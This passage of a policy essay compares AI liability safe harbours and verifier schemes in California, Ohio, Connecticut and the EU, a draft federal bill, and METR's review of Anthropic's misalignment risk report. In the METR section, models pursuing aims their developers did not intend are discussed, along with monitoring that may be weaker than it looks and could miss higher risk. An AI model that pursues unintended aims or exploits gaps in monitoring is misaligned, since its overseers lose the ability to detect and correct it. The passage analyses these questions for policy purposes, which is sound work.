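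The committee called this "near total immunity". Its example was a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the system's developer. Deployers would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional. A certifier that did its job badly would have risked only losing its designation. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

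Supporters of the bill, who included AI researchers, argued that the technology changes too fast for ordinary regulators and that independent experts could update standards more quickly. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already consider good standards, so a company that met them would have a strong defence even without immunity. The group added that injured people should not lose their claims because a company had met poor standards.

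In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The user of a certified dosing app could have rebutted it with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it, such as a demonstration on a phone. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that a later amendment removed the presumption.

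Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place and not to its result, so a claimant might also use an audit, for instance to show that the company had read a warning.

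The law is voluntary. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors that the agency designates as expert in assessing risk. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered ones from performing covered audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Covered audits examine the controls on AI systems. The dosing app is ordinary software that an AI wrote, so an audit of the coding agent might be covered while an audit of the app might not.

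### Ohio and Connecticut

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is much closer to SB 813's original design. It creates a presumption "against liability" for injuries and property damage if a licensed verifier had verified the AI model or application for the risk that caused the harm.

The injured person can rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the defendant did something on a list and that this caused the injury. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring required corrections. It doesn't include ordinary carelessness by the defendant or the verifier. If the verifier forgot to try ".5", an honest company that had its product verified for dosing errors would keep its protection. This is the false pass that critics worry about, and under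 the bill the user bears the loss.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings in March 2026 and no vote. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it by the end of the year.

Connecticut chose a weaker form. The Senate removed a safe harbour programme from an earlier version of SB 5 and added a pilot for up to five verifiers, which runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an analysis of the amended bill, says that a company can use verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks the state approved that verifier to assess. A company can't use it if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make required corrections. Companies also can't use it in the attorney general's enforcement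 cases.

The governor has since signed SB 5, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports. CBIA, the state's main business association, complained in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot provides no "true legal safe harbor". The complaint is fair from a business's point of view, because evidence that a jury may disregard gives little certainty.

Ohio's bill and Connecticut's pilot apply to injury and property damage, as did the original SB 813. None of them would protect the payment company from claims by the shops, whose losses are purely financial. It is odd to limit liability only for injury and property damage, since the case for doing so is stronger for business losses than for injuries.

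### The EU's presumption of conformity

European law also gives companies a presumption for meeting a standard, but it serves a different purpose. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard, regulators presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can meet the requirements another way, but then it has to show that its method meets them.

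The presumption helps a company satisfy regulators and put its product on the market, but it isn't a defence to a claim for damages. Under Directive 2024/2853, an app that turns .5 into 5 can be defective whichever standard its maker followed. In a negligence claim, a national court may treat compliance as evidence of care, and California settled on roughly the same approach.

A court can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule, but doesn't presume that a product was safe because it met a voluntary standard.

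The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from December 2027. Work on standards for the AI Act has run late, which is partly why the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

A federal law could replace some of the American state schemes. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft mainly covers when the government may stop the release of an advanced model, but it would also affect who counts as a recognised checker. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would override some state laws and would not require outside evaluators to hold a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

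Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argues that Anthropic's draft might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have had a federal centre license and discipline auditors and set their conflict-of-interest rules.

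The committee's analysis also records Anthropic's position in June. The company's policy framework called for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and suggested that governments explore licensing them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". The October draft seems hard to reconcile with that position. Anthropic told critics that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the draft's override of state laws covered ordinary claims for damages, companies would be better protected from liability than under most safe harbours, without having to pass any check.

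There is a reasonable argument for starting without licences, because capable evaluators are already working and California's register of auditors may not exist until 2029. But an unlicensed system would also admit firms that approve whatever a client sends them, and a company looking for a quick pass would go to them first.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how useful an evaluator can be without a licence. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

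But METR did not think Anthropic had shown this. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It had also seen examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, suggesting that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

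A pass-or-fail certificate would have shown METR's agreement but not its reasons. If a safe harbour depended only on the conclusion, Anthropic would have gained protection because its models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and it might have kept that protection as they improved. Anthropic would not have qualified if the law also required adequate evidence. Likewise, a testing body might guess correctly that a payment service is sound after reading only the builder's test results, but that guess shouldn't protect the company when the next release charges people twice.

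### Conditions that might answer the objection

A legislature could keep some of the benefits of a safe harbour while reducing the harm from a false pass. The three state schemes include only some of the conditions needed to do this.

| Condition | California (enacted) | Ohio (pending) | Connecticut (enacted pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the builder | Yes, though the builder may pay | Yes | Yes |
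| Disclosure of what was not checked | No | Partly: protection covers only named risks | Partly: evidence counts only for approved risks |
| Liability or insurance for the verifier | No | No | None in the official analysis |
| Loss of protection after known failures | No protection to lose | Yes, but hard to prove | Yes, if the company ignored required corrections |
| Limits on checks by AI alone | No | No | None in the official analysis |

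Of the three schemes, California's has the most specific rules on independence. A verifier can't depend on the company for its operations or management, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the company may still choose and pay the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please it. A state could instead assign the verifiers and pay them from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. None of the schemes requires the verifier to work from the specification before it sees the builder's tests, so a financially independent verifier could still copy the builder's mistake about silent banks.

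Disclosure would have more effect if protection covered only what the verifier reported testing. That would counter an auditor's incentive to write vaguely. A report saying that "management has described its retry procedures" would give the payment company no protection for retries, so the company would insist on a more definite statement. An Illinois bill, SB 315, requires audits of large AI developers. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill's audit reports must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, but the bill offers no safe harbour that could be tied to that disclosure.

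If a safe harbour takes away the user's claim against the company, someone else should be able to pay. The verifier is an obvious choice, since a careless certifier may already owe damages to people who relied on its work. A state could require verifiers to carry insurance, as the SAFETY Act requires of sellers. Under Ohio's bill, though, a careless verifier could try to claim protection too, because the bill doesn't say which defendants its presumption covers. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, however, describes it as a presumption for developers and deployers.

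A compensation fund is another possibility. Since 1988, Americans injured by certain vaccines have been able to claim from a federal fund without proving carelessness, and the law has protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease prevented, pays for the fund. A small levy on verified medical apps could compensate the rare user injured by an app that should have failed its check. But unlike liability, a flat levy would give neither the app company nor its verifier any reason to check more carefully.

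Protection should also end when the company learns that the check was wrong. Suppose two users report the ".5" fault a week after the app passes, and the company does nothing. Ohio's bill would let a third user overcome the presumption if the company had hidden the reports from the verifier, but would require clear and convincing evidence. A simpler rule would end protection on the day the company received a credible report, unless it promptly warned users or withdrew the release. A certificate for one version is also weak evidence about the next. Connecticut's pilot makes verifiers reassess a model after a material change, which would be demanding for a company whose agents change its software ten times a day.

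None of these schemes addresses checks that only an AI performs. California and Ohio consider whether a verifier has qualified staff, but qualified people can sign reports that they haven't read. Banning AI-only checks completely would be a mistake, since a separate AI verifier is cheap and can catch faults that the builder's tests miss. A legislature could adopt something like the aviation rule. It would give protection only if a competent person had reviewed the tests or the verifier had evidence that its AI reliably catches the kind of fault at issue. The agency that recognises verifiers could test them by submitting programs with planted faults, then withdraw recognition from verifiers that approved too many of those programs.
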